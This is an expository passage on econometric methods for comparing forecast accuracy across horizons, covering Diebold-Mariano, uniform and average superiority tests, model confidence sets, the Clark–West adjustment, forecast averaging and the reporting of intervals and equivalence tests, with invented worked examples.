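In their replication, Monschang and colleagues re-examined the four series that Quaedvlieg had discussed in detail and for which he had found uniform superiority. With the normal critical value, the results for an inventory-to-sales ratio and the six-month Treasury bill rate are significant when the comparison includes only the two-month horizon, but lose significance as soon as longer horizons are added. The results for employment and a corporate bond yield are not significant for any set of horizons.

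They go too far in reading the negative statistics for employment as showing that direct forecasts are better. A negative minimum means only that iterated forecasts were less accurate at one or more horizons, and in Quaedvlieg's results iterated forecasts were significantly better at 13 consecutive horizons from 10 months onwards.

The 2023 paper described Quaedvlieg's results on uniform superiority as statistically invalid. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2026) published a later version in the *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics*, where Quaedvlieg's paper had also appeared. Its abstract does not repeat the criticism, but it still presents a test with the correct size and now describes an extended comparison of direct and iterated forecasts. Quaedvlieg does not appear to have published a reply. The criticism does not affect his average test, which provides most of his evidence for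 iterated forecasts.

The corrected test is very demanding because the smallest statistic has to exceed 1.645, so B has to be significantly better at every horizon separately. It needs no Bonferroni adjustment, since one lucky horizon cannot produce a rejection. If B is truly better at three horizons and has an independent 80 percent chance of passing at each, it passes at all three only 51 percent of the time. Even in 1987–1996, when the SPF's lead over the no-change forecast was clearest, its smallest periodogram statistic was 1.55, below the one-sided critical value of 1.94 for 40 quarters.

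Monschang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform superiority will seldom be established, and suggest a compromise that needs no weights. The economist sorts each model's expected losses across horizons from smallest to largest, then adds them up in that order. B ranks higher than A if its running total is never above A's and is below it at least once. This may not help much in practice, because losses usually grow with the horizon. The smallest loss is therefore normally the one at the shortest horizon, and a model that is worse than its rival there could not rank higher.

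### When a reversal is established

In the following invented example, a positive average differential favours B.

| Quarters ahead | Average *d* | Standard error | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.43 |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

B leads at one and two quarters, and A leads at three. B's lead at one quarter is significant when tested separately, since its statistic of 2.14 exceeds the critical value of 1.96, but not after the Bonferroni adjustment for three horizons, which raises the critical value to 2.39. B is not uniformly superior, because the smallest statistic across the horizons is −0.60.

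The result of the average test depends on the weights. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 between the averages at one and three quarters, and 0.6 between those at neighbouring horizons. The statistic is 0.95 with equal weights on all three horizons, and 2.00 with equal weights on the first two and none on the third. An economist who chose the weights after seeing the table could get either result.

None of these tests shows whether relative accuracy changes with the horizon. For that, the economist has to test the difference between two of the averages. Between one and three quarters, the difference is 0.30 − (−0.12) = 0.42, and its standard error is

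√(0.14² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.4 × 0.14 × 0.20) = 0.193

The t-statistic is 2.18, so B's advantage does appear to shrink between one and three quarters, but this evidence is fragile. If the economist picked this pair of horizons from the three possible pairs because it showed the largest change, the Bonferroni value of 2.39 applies again. The result also depends on the correlation of 0.4, which has to be estimated from the same short sample. If the correlation were below about 0.24, the statistic would be less than 1.96.

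Even a clear difference between the horizons would not show that the ranking reverses, because B's advantage could shrink or disappear without A becoming the better model. At three quarters, the 95 percent interval for the expected differential runs from −0.51 to 0.27, which includes a true lead for B almost as large as the one observed at one quarter.

To establish a reversal between two horizons chosen in advance, the economist has to show that B is better at one and A is better at the other, which requires a statistic above 1.645 at the first and below −1.645 at the second. The ordinary one-sided critical value is enough because, as with uniform superiority, both tests have to pass. In the example, the average differential at three quarters would have to be about −0.33 instead of −0.12. Kernel ridge regression's apparent reversal against the autoregression in US growth forecasts passes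 neither test, with statistics of 1.41 and −0.77.

Short samples will almost never meet this standard. Suppose the reversal is real, with B's average squared error 10 percent lower at one horizon and A's 10 percent lower at the other, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. With 40 quarters, no overlap and independent results at the two horizons, each one-sided test detects the better model's advantage about 19 percent of the time, and both do so between 3 and 4 percent of the time. The test for a change in relative accuracy would detect the reversal about 19 percent of the time. Failure to establish a reversal is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

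### Keeping different models at different horizons

Fosten and Gutknecht object that neither of Quaedvlieg's standards helps when different models really are best at different horizons. The uniform test is then inconclusive, and the average test may keep both models at every horizon, although each is clearly worse at some horizon. Their method tests every horizon but adjusts for the number of tests. They find the horizon with the largest gap between the models and use a bootstrap to estimate how large the largest gap would be by chance. If the gap is significant, they drop the less accurate model at that horizon only and repeat the procedure with the remaining horizons.

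In their simulations with 100 observations, four horizons and two equally accurate models, separate tests at the 10 percent level rejected equal accuracy 21 percent of the time on average, while their method rejected it 10 percent of the time. However, their method has lower power. When each model was moderately better at two of the four horizons, it rejected equal accuracy 33 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 percent for separate tests.

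They applied the method to US GDP growth from 1994 to 2019 (103 quarters), comparing a factor model that uses many monthly indicators with a one-lag autoregression. The horizons here are the dates on which they updated the forecasts, every ten days until just before the official release, or 11 times for each quarter. When they tested each date separately on squared errors, they dropped the autoregression at the second and third dates and the factor model at the fifth. With the joint adjustment, they kept both models at all 11 dates. The differences in average squared error were tiny, so the change in which model was dropped was very probably noise.

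For business investment, the same method kept both models for the first two months of the quarter and then dropped the autoregression at every later date. This pattern is more plausible, because the factor model gains information as monthly data arrive. However, the method used a 75 percent confidence level, well below the usual 90 or 95 percent. With absolute errors, fewer of the differences for investment were significant.

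### More than two models

The model confidence set, which Karagiannakis used to narrow down his specifications, suits comparisons with many models and no natural benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced it in 2011. The economist tests whether all the models are equally accurate by comparing the largest pairwise DM statistic with a bootstrap critical value. If the test rejects, the economist removes a model and tests the rest again, stopping at the first test that does not reject. In large samples, the remaining models include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

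Quaedvlieg extends the procedure to several horizons by replacing each pairwise DM statistic with either the uniform or the average statistic. The uniform statistics have different critical values for different pairs, so he measures how far each statistic exceeds its own critical value. To find how large the biggest excess would be by chance, he has to run a new bootstrap inside each bootstrap sample. The uniform version may remove models too readily because it relies on the pairwise critical values that Monschang and colleagues showed to be too low.

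Adding horizons can make the set much smaller. Quaedvlieg simulated ten models with 250 observations. One model was the best, and the gaps between models were small but grew with the horizon. On average, 4.5 of the nine inferior models stayed in the set with one horizon, 1.9 with five, and 1.2 with 20. But longer horizons help only if the gaps grow about as fast as the noise. In his simulations of two models, when the gap was the same at every horizon and the noise increased quickly, going from one horizon to 20 cut the uniform test's power from 47 to 20 percent. Quarterly growth forecasts may be closer to this case, since good forecasts become more alike as the horizon lengthens.

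With a few dozen quarters, most models usually stay in the set. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the largest of 45 statistics is often high by chance, so the critical value must be higher than the 1.96 used for a single pair. A Bonferroni adjustment would raise it to 3.26. The bootstrap critical value is lower than that because the statistics are correlated, but it is still well above 1.96. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, detecting a 10 percent difference in average squared error with 80 percent power would take almost 1,200 quarters at 3.26, compared with about 550 at 1.96.

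The variance estimates are also poor, because a few forecasts can't provide reliable estimates of covariances at distant lags. *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) therefore applies Quaedvlieg's uniform set to its small number of forecasts but replaces his variance estimator, which uses covariances at all lags, with one that ignores the distant ones.

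A model can also stay in the set because its performance is erratic. Suppose that over 40 quarters one model's average squared error is 0.4 above the leader's, and the quarterly difference between them has a standard deviation of 3. The t-statistic is 0.84, so the model stays. Another model is worse by only 0.1, but its quarterly difference from the leader has a standard deviation of 0.2. Its t-statistic is 3.16, and the procedure may well remove it.

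## Whether a ranking should need statistical significance

Most comparisons over a few dozen quarters find no significant difference between the leading models, but a central bank still has to publish a forecast. Whether it should use the model with the lowest past error or keep a simple default depends on the purpose of the ranking. A forecaster may only want the best forecast of next quarter's growth. A researcher may want to judge a forecasting method as economists would use it, including its estimation window and the errors in its estimated coefficients. Another may want to know which model is closer to the truth, setting aside the errors that come from estimating its coefficients in a short sample.

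### Choosing a forecast for next quarter

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argued that a hypothesis test is the wrong tool for choosing among forecasting models. A test rejects the null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong, which makes sense if wrongly rejecting it is worse than wrongly keeping it. But a more complicated model takes little extra effort to use, so Kunst saw no reason to favour the simpler one. He also thought it implausible that two rough approximations of a complex economy would be exactly equally accurate.

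In the earlier example, requiring significance raises the expected squared error. Model B's average squared error is 10 percent lower than A's, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the sample covers 40 quarters. An economist who picks the model with the lower past error chooses the worse one 23 percent of the time, so the expected squared error exceeds B's by 2.3 percent of A's. Suppose instead that the economist keeps a default model unless the rival's lead has a t-statistic above 1.96, and that the default is equally likely to be A or B. If the default is A, the economist keeps it 89 percent of the time. Averaged over both defaults, the expected squared error exceeds B's by 4.4 percent of A's.

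A t-statistic of 1.96 in the rival's favour is about 19 times as likely if the rival is better as it is if the default is better. So waiting for 1.96 before switching to the rival is the best rule here only if the economist was already about 95 percent sure that the default was better.

By Kunst's reasoning, an economist choosing between kernel ridge regression and the autoregression for US growth should use kernel ridge regression one quarter ahead and the autoregression two quarters ahead. The DM statistics of 1.41 and −0.77 don't establish that the ranking reverses, but they are the best guide if the economist knows nothing else about the two models.

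Kunst also argues that comparing out-of-sample errors already penalizes complexity, because badly estimated coefficients produce bad forecasts. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, compare this penalty with that of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which selects models by their fit minus a penalty for each coefficient. In large samples, AIC adds an unnecessary coefficient if its t-statistic exceeds √2, or 1.41, which happens by chance about 16 percent of the time. In Costantini and Kunst's small samples, choosing the model with the lowest past error was about as strict as a test at the 20 percent level. Adding a 5 percent test makes the selection stricter still.

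### Simulations of both rules

Kunst's simulations only partly support him. He generated data from an ARMA(1,1) process, in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous shock. He then forecast the data with an autoregression, a moving-average model (which uses only past shocks) and the full ARMA model, each estimated on 100 observations. He concluded that, with ten forecasts to compare, the DM test would fail to choose between the autoregression and the moving-average model in about 90 percent of cases.

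But when he measured the accuracy of the chosen forecasts, picking the model with the lowest past error generally did worse than keeping the autoregression unless a rival was significantly better. The autoregression was a good default because its forecasts were rarely far off. When he made the moving-average model the default, the significance test made forecasts worse for strongly autoregressive data.

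Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, used larger evaluation samples. With 100 observations, they compared the models on 48 forecasts and used the chosen model to predict the next value. When the data came from an ARMA(1,1), the Diebold-Mariano (DM) test made forecasts worse in almost every case except where the autoregression was correct. They also tried 48 designs in which the models were not nested and the data usually came from a more complex process than either model. In these designs, the test improved forecasts in 34 and worsened them in 10 with 100 observations. With 200 observations, it improved them in 25 and worsened them in 12.

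Both studies also simulated UK inflation from a model fitted to actual data. The table gives average squared errors one step ahead.

| Study and sample | Always autoregression | Always ARMA | Lowest past error | Autoregression unless DM test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, 100 observations | 0.189 | 0.179 | 0.178 | 0.187 |
| 2011, 200 observations | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| 2018, 100 observations | 0.174 | 0.197 | 0.183 | 0.181 |
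| 2018, 200 observations | 0.183 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 0.183 |

In the 2011 study, ARMA was more accurate and the test made forecasts worse. In the 2018 study, the autoregression was more accurate and the test improved forecasts slightly, although the paper's conclusion describes the test as harmful in this design. The rankings may differ because the studies estimated the ARMA models differently.

In another design, based on a model of US output with separate equations for recessions and expansions, the test made almost no difference. In 1,000 simulations of 100 observations each, the forecast chosen with the test was closer to the outcome 123 times and further away 122 times. Overall, the test helps when the default is the better forecast and hurts when it is not, but the forecaster doesn't know beforehand whether the default is better.

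### When a default deserves protection

Changing models can be disruptive. Staff have to learn the new one, and a central bank may have to explain why its forecast moved when the economy did not. This disruption justifies requiring a minimum gain in accuracy, but not necessarily a statistically significant one. In the example above, suppose the disruption is as harmful as a 5 percent increase in squared error, which is half of what the better model would save. If the economist thinks either model is equally likely to be better, switching is worthwhile once the t-statistic exceeds 0.73. The harm would have to be 90 percent of the possible gain to justify a cutoff of 1.96. A one-time disruption also matters less if the institution will use the new model for years.

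The case for keeping a default model is stronger after a wide search. Suppose an economist compares a default with ten rivals, and the default's true average squared error is 10 percent lower than each of theirs. Over 40 quarters, at least one rival will look better than the default 92 percent of the time if the ten results are independent, and about 66 percent of the time if every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5. In either case, picking the model with the lowest past error would usually replace the best model with a worse one. If the economist switched only when a rival's test statistic exceeded 1.96, that mistake would happen about 3 percent of the time with independent results.

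### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold, who co-invented the DM test, thinks many economists use it for the wrong purpose. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), he writes that the test was for comparing forecasts, not models. An economist who receives forecasts from two institutions can compare only their errors, but one who has two models also has all the data used to fit them. For comparing models, Diebold recommends simpler tests that use the full sample.

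If an extra predictor explains 5 percent of the variance of growth, a t-test on its coefficient using all 120 quarters of data will be significant at the 5 percent level about 71 percent of the time. If the economist instead holds out the last 40 quarters and runs a DM test on them, the test will reject equal accuracy only about 11 percent of the time, even if the coefficients are known exactly. The DM test rejects less often because it uses a third of the data and relies only on the difference in squared errors, which is a noisy measure of the predictor's effect.

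Economists often defend out-of-sample tests as protection against overfitting, but in the working-paper version of *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold calls this hunch largely false. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, agree that out-of-sample tests can have much less power than full-sample tests, but consider them less prone to data mining. They add that the tests can show how a model's performance has changed and how useful the model would have been at the time. The full-sample t-test in the example is valid only if the economist did not choose the predictor by searching the same 120 quarters.

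Economists rarely limit the DM test to finished forecasts. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the test would have been much less successful if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as surveys, because there are few of them.

### Two meanings of equal accuracy

Economists who compare models out of sample may also mean different things by "equal accuracy." Kenneth West (1996) and later Clark and McCracken meant accuracy with the true coefficients, while Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2006) meant accuracy with the estimated coefficients.

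The two nested forecasts in Shin and Schor's simulations show the difference. The smaller model always predicts zero, and the larger one predicts the average of the last R quarters. The table gives each model's expected squared error for several true averages when the shocks have a variance of 1.

| True average | Predict zero | Predict the true average | Estimated average, R = 25 | Estimated average, R = 100 |
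|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

The models are equally accurate by West's definition only if the true average is zero, and by Giacomini and White's, with a 25-quarter window, if it is 0.2. If the true average is 0.1, the smaller model is wrong but forecasts better with that window than the larger one, which is correct. One paper could then reject West's hypothesis of equal accuracy in favour of the larger model while another rejects Giacomini and White's in favour of the smaller, and both would be right. With a 100-quarter window, the two models would be equally accurate at that average by Giacomini and White's definition.

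The 2018 study by Costantini and Kunst found the same effect in the ARMA(1,1) design. With 50 observations, the one-lag autoregression forecast better than the correct model over much of the range of coefficients they tried. With 100 observations, it did so over a smaller part of that range.

### The Clark–West adjustment

Ordinary DM critical values are wrong for West's hypothesis when models are nested. If the extra coefficients are zero, the two models make identical forecasts at the true parameter values, so *d* is zero in every quarter. Any differences between the actual forecasts then come from estimation error, which makes the larger model less accurate on average. A test that ignores this will rarely favour the larger model even when its predictors matter.

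Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. Let *f*₁ be the smaller model's forecast, *f*₂ the larger one's and *y* the outcome. The adjusted differential is

(*y* − *f*₁)² − [(*y* − *f*₂)² − (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²] = 2(*y* − *f*₁)(*f*₂ − *f*₁)

If the extra predictors are useless, the gap between the forecasts is noise. This noise raises the larger model's average squared error by the average of (*f*₁ − *f*₂)², and the adjustment subtracts that amount. As the right-hand side shows, the test checks whether the larger model moves the forecast in the direction of the smaller model's error. A one-sided test with the normal critical value of 1.645 is approximately correct.

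Suppose the smaller model has an average squared error of 4.0 over 40 quarters, the larger one has 4.2, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 2.0. The adjustment subtracts that gap from the larger model's error, leaving 2.2, which is 1.8 less than the smaller model's error. With a standard error of 0.9, the t-statistic is 2.0, so the test favours the larger model even though its forecasts were less accurate. An economist could reasonably conclude that the extra predictors contain information and still use the smaller model for next quarter's forecast.

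Economists may not know whether two models overlap enough to make the same forecasts at the true coefficient values. In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) add random noise to the numerator and denominator of the DM statistic so that economists don't have to test for overlap first.

### An objection to Giacomini and White's hypothesis

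Giacomini and White's hypothesis also has a stricter, conditional version, in which neither forecast has an expected advantage in any quarter, given everything known when the economist makes them. Zhu and Timmermann show that this is almost impossible. The difference in squared errors can be written as

*d* = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ − 2*y*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂)

Both forecasts are known in advance, so if they differ, the expected value of *d* is zero only if the expected outcome is halfway between them. If one model predicts 3 percent growth and the other 1 percent, expected growth has to be 2 percent. If the economist then changes the estimation window and the forecasts become 3.2 and 1.2 percent, expected growth would have to be 2.2 percent for *d* to still have an expected value of zero, but changing the window does not change expected growth.

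The models can still be equally accurate on average. However, Giacomini and White's simplest statistic relies on the conditional hypothesis to treat *d* as uncorrelated over time. In one of Zhu and Timmermann's simulations, with skewed shocks, 100 forecasts and a ten-observation rolling window, this statistic wrongly rejected equal average accuracy 17 percent of the time at the 5 percent level, and the DM test did so 16 percent of the time. A t-test on the averages of the two halves of the sample wrongly rejected it 5 percent of the time, but its critical value is 12.7, so it would miss most real differences.

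With an expanding window, the larger model's coefficient estimates improve as the estimation sample grows and its relative accuracy changes, so there may be no single accuracy gap to test. In an example where two forecasts have equal expected accuracy throughout, Zhu and Timmermann found that a test using the usual cutoff of 1.96 rejects equal accuracy about 16 percent of the time in large samples if evaluation starts halfway through the data.

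### A test for forecasts from unknown models

To test West's hypothesis, an economist usually needs to know how each forecaster estimated the model, which SPF panelists do not publish. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require this information. Like the fluctuation test, it averages *d* over a moving window and takes the largest absolute value of those averages, but its windows are much shorter, at 3 quarters for 50 forecasts and 5 for 100. In such short windows, ordinary shocks are much larger than the effect of estimation error, so estimation error hardly matters. The critical value comes from extreme value theory.

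The table gives rejection rates at the 5 percent level for models first estimated on 100 observations. In the first two designs, the models are equally accurate at their true coefficient values. In the last design, one model's predictor becomes useless for the final fifth of the evaluation sample.

| Design | Forecasts | New test | DM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, least squares | 50 | 3% | 6% |
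| Equal accuracy, least squares | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| Equal accuracy, instrumental variables | 50 | 7% | 29% |
| Equal accuracy, instrumental variables | 100 | 9% | 35% |
| One model worse in the final fifth | 50 | 3% | 7% |
| One model worse in the final fifth | 100 | 8% | 10% |
| One model worse in the final fifth | 400 | 35% | 33% |

Estimation error badly distorts the DM test when models are estimated with instrumental variables, a method for predictors that are correlated with the model's errors. It does not do so with ordinary least squares, which is much more common in forecasting. With 50 forecasts, the new test rejects no more often when one model is worse than when the two are equal, so it is of little use for the sample sizes economists usually have.

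Demetrescu and colleagues used the test to compare one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with simple statistical forecasts, using 124 to 227 quarters for each comparison. The survey's advantage came mainly from short recessionary periods, and the forecasts were similar in calmer times. Rejecting equal accuracy shows that one forecast was better at some point, which may not help a forecaster choose between them for an ordinary quarter.

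### Averaging when the ranking is unclear

Forecasters can also avoid choosing. If two forecasts have average squared errors of *a* and *b* and their errors have a correlation of ρ and a mean of zero, the average of the two forecasts has an expected squared error of

(*a* + *b* + 2ρ√(*ab*)) ÷ 4

The table compares this with the two selection rules for *a* = 1, *b* = 0.9 and 40 past quarters. The default is again equally likely to be either model.

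| Correlation of errors | Lowest past error | Default unless significant | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

When the correlation is 0.9, the average is almost as accurate as the better model, and the forecaster doesn't have to know which one that is. When it is 0.7, the average beats both models because their errors partly cancel. When it is 0.99, the errors cancel very little and 40 quarters are usually enough to identify the better model, so selecting a model is more accurate than averaging. Averaging also does badly if one model is much worse than the other. With *b* = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, its expected squared error is 0.69.

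Equal weights can be better than a larger weight on the more accurate model, because the best weight has to be estimated. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9, the best weight on B is 0.76, which would reduce the expected squared error from 0.902 under equal weights to 0.889. But estimating that weight from 40 quarters adds about 0.022, for a total of 0.911.

Studies of actual forecasts support the same conclusion. James Stock and Mark Watson (2004), in *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set*, found that the most successful combinations, such as the simple mean, were those that responded least to the forecasts' recent performance. Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested many ways of weighting the forecasts in the ECB's survey, which had begun only in 1999. For growth and unemployment, few beat the simple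 average. The results for inflation were better, but after correcting for the number of methods tried, Genre and colleagues warned against assuming that the gains would last.

Averaging forecasts also limits the damage from choosing the wrong model at a given horizon. The RMSE of an average of two forecasts cannot exceed the average of their RMSEs. Before the pandemic, kernel ridge regression's RMSE ratio to the autoregression was 0.84 one quarter ahead and 1.04 two quarters ahead. An equal average of the two forecasts would therefore have had a ratio of at most 0.92 at one quarter and 1.02 at two, whether or not the reversal in ranking was due to chance.

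## How to report uncertainty at each horizon

Tables of forecast results usually give one RMSE ratio for each model and horizon, often with ratios below 1 in bold. A ratio of 0.93 means that the model beat the benchmark in the sample, but readers can't tell from it whether the sample was long enough to distinguish the accuracy of the two forecasts, or whether one recession produced the whole gain. An economist can report most of this missing information using the same loss differentials that produced the ratio.

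### A worked row

Suppose an economist compares a model with an autoregression over 40 quarters at one horizon. The autoregression's MSE is 4.00 and the model's is 3.46, so the average differential is 0.54 in the model's favour and the RMSE ratio is √(3.46/4.00) = 0.93. The economist estimates the long-run variance with the weighted periodogram, one of the fixed-smoothing methods, and gets a standard error of 0.45. The critical value, from a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, is 2.447. The 95 percent interval for the expected differential is therefore

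0.54 ± 2.447 × 0.45 = −0.56 to 1.64

To turn this into RMSE ratios, the economist can hold the benchmark's MSE at 4.00. The model's MSE then lies between 2.36 and 4.56, and the ratio between 0.77 and 1.07. The data are compatible with a model RMSE anywhere from 23 percent below the benchmark's to 7 percent above it.

| What to report at each horizon | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts (P) | 40 |
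| Benchmark and model MSE | 4.00 and 3.46 |
| RMSE ratio | 0.93 |
| Average loss differential | 0.54 |
| Standard error and variance method | 0.45, weighted periodogram, three cycles |
| 95 percent interval for the differential | −0.56 to 1.64 |
| The same interval as RMSE ratios | 0.77 to 1.07 |
| Smallest difference the test would detect 80 percent of the time | 1.5 (an RMSE ratio of 0.79) |

Holding the benchmark's MSE fixed is a shortcut, because that MSE is also an estimate. A more exact method tests a range of candidate ratios. For each candidate *r*, the economist subtracts *r*² times the benchmark's squared error from the model's squared error in every quarter and tests whether the average difference is zero. The interval contains every *r* that the test does not reject. If the two MSEs are as noisy as they would be with normal errors that are uncorrelated over time, this interval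 runs from 0.79 to 1.10.

The smallest difference the test would detect 80 percent of the time is about 3.4 standard errors. This is larger than the critical value because the test would detect a true difference equal to the critical value only about half the time. Here the model's MSE would have to be about 38 percent lower than the benchmark's. If a 10 percent gain is the most anyone could expect, the test had little chance of finding it. Calculating power at the observed difference of 0.54 would add no information beyond the p-value of 0.28, which determines the result.

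The economist should also show how the interval changes with the variance method. Suppose the standard error is 0.52 with two cycles and 0.40 with four. The critical values are 2.78 and 2.31, so the intervals are −0.90 to 1.98 and −0.38 to 1.46. Both include zero, and the standard error would have to fall below 0.22 for the difference to be significant, so the conclusion does not depend on this choice. Shin and Schor's bandwidth plot also includes simulated estimates of how much each choice distorts the test's size and reduces its power. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* repeats the test at each horizon with several variance estimators and reports all the results.

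### Results for the whole comparison

A table with several horizons also needs a joint result, for the reasons Quaedvlieg and his critics debated. The easiest to add is a wider interval. With the Bonferroni critical value of 3.29 for three horizons, the interval in the example becomes −0.94 to 2.02. An economist who cares about average accuracy across horizons can instead report an interval for the average differential, along with the weights.

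Readers also need to know which other specifications the economist tried. Suppose the ratio of 0.93 is the best of 24, with the others ranging up to 1.08. If the median is 0.99 and 15 of the 24 specifications beat the autoregressive benchmark, a typical specification was hardly better than the benchmark. A small chart of all 24 ratios at each horizon would show this, as well as whether a reversal appears in most specifications or only in the one the economist chose to feature.

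Plotting the running total of the loss differentials shows when the model gained its lead. In the example, the line ends at 40 × 0.54 = 21.6. A steady climb means the model was usually a little better, while a flat line with one jump means a single episode decided the ranking. Plotting all the horizons on the same dates shows whether the same episode helped the model at one horizon and hurt it at another.

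The economist can then repeat the comparison without the most influential quarters. Suppose the benchmark's squared error in one quarter was 36 and the model's was 24. That quarter accounts for 12 of the model's total lead of 21.6 in summed squared error, and without it the RMSE ratio rises from 0.93 to 0.96. The rule for dropping quarters should be the same for both models, such as dropping the two quarters with the largest absolute differentials, because removing only the quarters that helped the winner will always shrink its lead. The economist should report the result without those quarters alongside the full-sample result.

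### Wording the results

The next table suggests wording for three cases. All the numbers assume 40 quarters and a benchmark MSE of 4.00.

| Case | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Supported advantage | Differential of 1.30, 95 percent interval 0.20 to 2.40 | "One quarter ahead, the model's RMSE was 18 percent lower than the autoregression's (95 percent interval: 3 to 37 percent lower). The data support an advantage at this horizon, but its size is very uncertain." |
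| Unresolved difference | Differential of 0.54, 95 percent interval −0.56 to 1.64 | "The model's RMSE was 7 percent lower, but the interval runs from 23 percent lower to 7 percent higher. Forty quarters are too few to tell which forecast is more accurate." |
| Supported reversal | Differential of 1.30 at one quarter and −1.80 at four, 90 percent intervals 0.43 to 2.17 and −3.16 to −0.44 | "The model was more accurate one quarter ahead and the autoregression four quarters ahead. We chose both horizons in advance, and the data support a difference in each direction." |

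Testing for a reversal requires two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, so the matching intervals are 90 percent. If only the one-quarter interval excluded zero, it would be accurate to say that the data support an advantage at one quarter but leave the comparison at four quarters unresolved. "The ranking reverses" would correctly describe the sample, but most readers would take it as a claim about the models.

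Telling these cases apart requires tests in both directions. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, a 2020 review of best practice in a neighbouring field, recommends reporting the p-values of two one-sided DM tests, since a single two-sided p-value does not show which forecast was better. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows the direction by colour, with green for forecasts significantly better than the benchmark and red for those significantly worse. Unresolved comparisons are left unmarked.

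### When a small difference means equality

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond "non-significant" results* that an insignificant difference can mean either that there is no meaningful difference, or that there is one but the sample is too small or noisy to reveal it. Economists often describe such a result as evidence that two forecasts are equally good, which overlooks the second possibility. In the worked row, the interval includes a 23 percent reduction in RMSE, which would matter to any forecaster.

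To show that two forecasts are about equally accurate, the economist has to choose an equivalence margin before testing, which is the largest difference in accuracy that would be too small to matter. The economist then runs two one-sided tests to rule out that the first forecast is better or worse than the second by more than the margin. At the 5 percent level, both tests pass if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

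If the equivalence margin is a 10 percent difference in RMSE in either direction and the benchmark MSE is 4.00, the MSE differential has to lie between −0.84 and 0.76. The 90 percent interval in the worked row is −0.33 to 1.41, so the test does not establish equivalence. No observed difference could have established it with this standard error, because even a difference of zero would have given an interval of −0.87 to 0.87. If the models were equally accurate, the economist would need about 110 quarters to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence with this margin, and about 430 quarters with a margin of 5 percent.

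The lower end of the interval is still useful because it rules out the model's RMSE being more than 10 percent higher than the benchmark's. That may be all a central bank needs to know if it wants to switch to the model for other reasons, such as a clearer economic interpretation.

Equivalence is easier to show when two models' forecasts are nearly the same. If their errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error in this example falls to about 0.18, and 40 quarters can be enough to show equivalence.

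The choice of margin is the weak point of equivalence testing. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a margin that is too small leaves the test with little power, while one that is too large makes the claim of equivalence meaningless. An economist who sets the margin after seeing the interval can always make it just wide enough to claim equivalence. For forecasts, a sensible margin is the largest loss of accuracy that would not change which model the institution uses.

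Unsupported claims of equality are common across economics. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) re-examined 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from leading journals. Between 36 and 63 percent of the estimates behind them failed lenient equivalence tests. In slides from 2025, Fitzgerald counted 279 such claims, all based on insignificant results, in the abstracts of articles published in the top five journals from 2020 to 2023. More than 72 percent of these claims had no qualification about significance, the size of the estimate or the lack of evidence.

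### Reporting in three recent studies

*MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) introduces a small neural network for forecasting monthly US data and compares it with an AR(1) and four other models. The evaluation is large for the field, with 123 series, about 300 monthly starting points and horizons from the current month to a year ahead. The main table gives each model's median RMSE ratio across the series, with ratios below 1 in bold. One star means that more than half of the series have a p-value below 0.10 in a one-sided DM test, and two and three stars mean the same for 0.05 and 0.01.

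The stars show how widespread an improvement is, and they rarely appear by chance. If a model were no better than the benchmark for any series, and every pair of DM statistics had a correlation of 0.5, more than half of a large group of series would pass the 10 percent test only about 3.5 percent of the time. But the rule is strict enough that the table would show no star even if 49 percent of the series passed, about five times as many as chance would produce on average.

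Neither the stars nor the bold type shows how large or how certain an improvement is. MACROCAST's median ratio for consumption and inventories one month ahead is 0.998 and has a star. The median ratio for housing a year ahead from Chronos-2, a much larger neural network, is 0.762 but has no star. In a separate table for single series, where the stars refer to ordinary DM tests, two models each have two stars for the unemployment rate one month ahead, although their ratios are 0.811 and 0.958. Intervals would show both the size of each gain and how precisely it is estimated.

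One-sided tests for improvement also cannot show whether a model that wins at one horizon is significantly worse at another. The paper's Bayesian vector autoregression, which models many series at once, has a forecast error ratio to the AR(1) of 0.814 for unemployment at one month, with two stars, and 1.046 at twelve months. Because the tests cover only improvements on the AR(1), readers cannot tell whether the data support the loss at twelve months.

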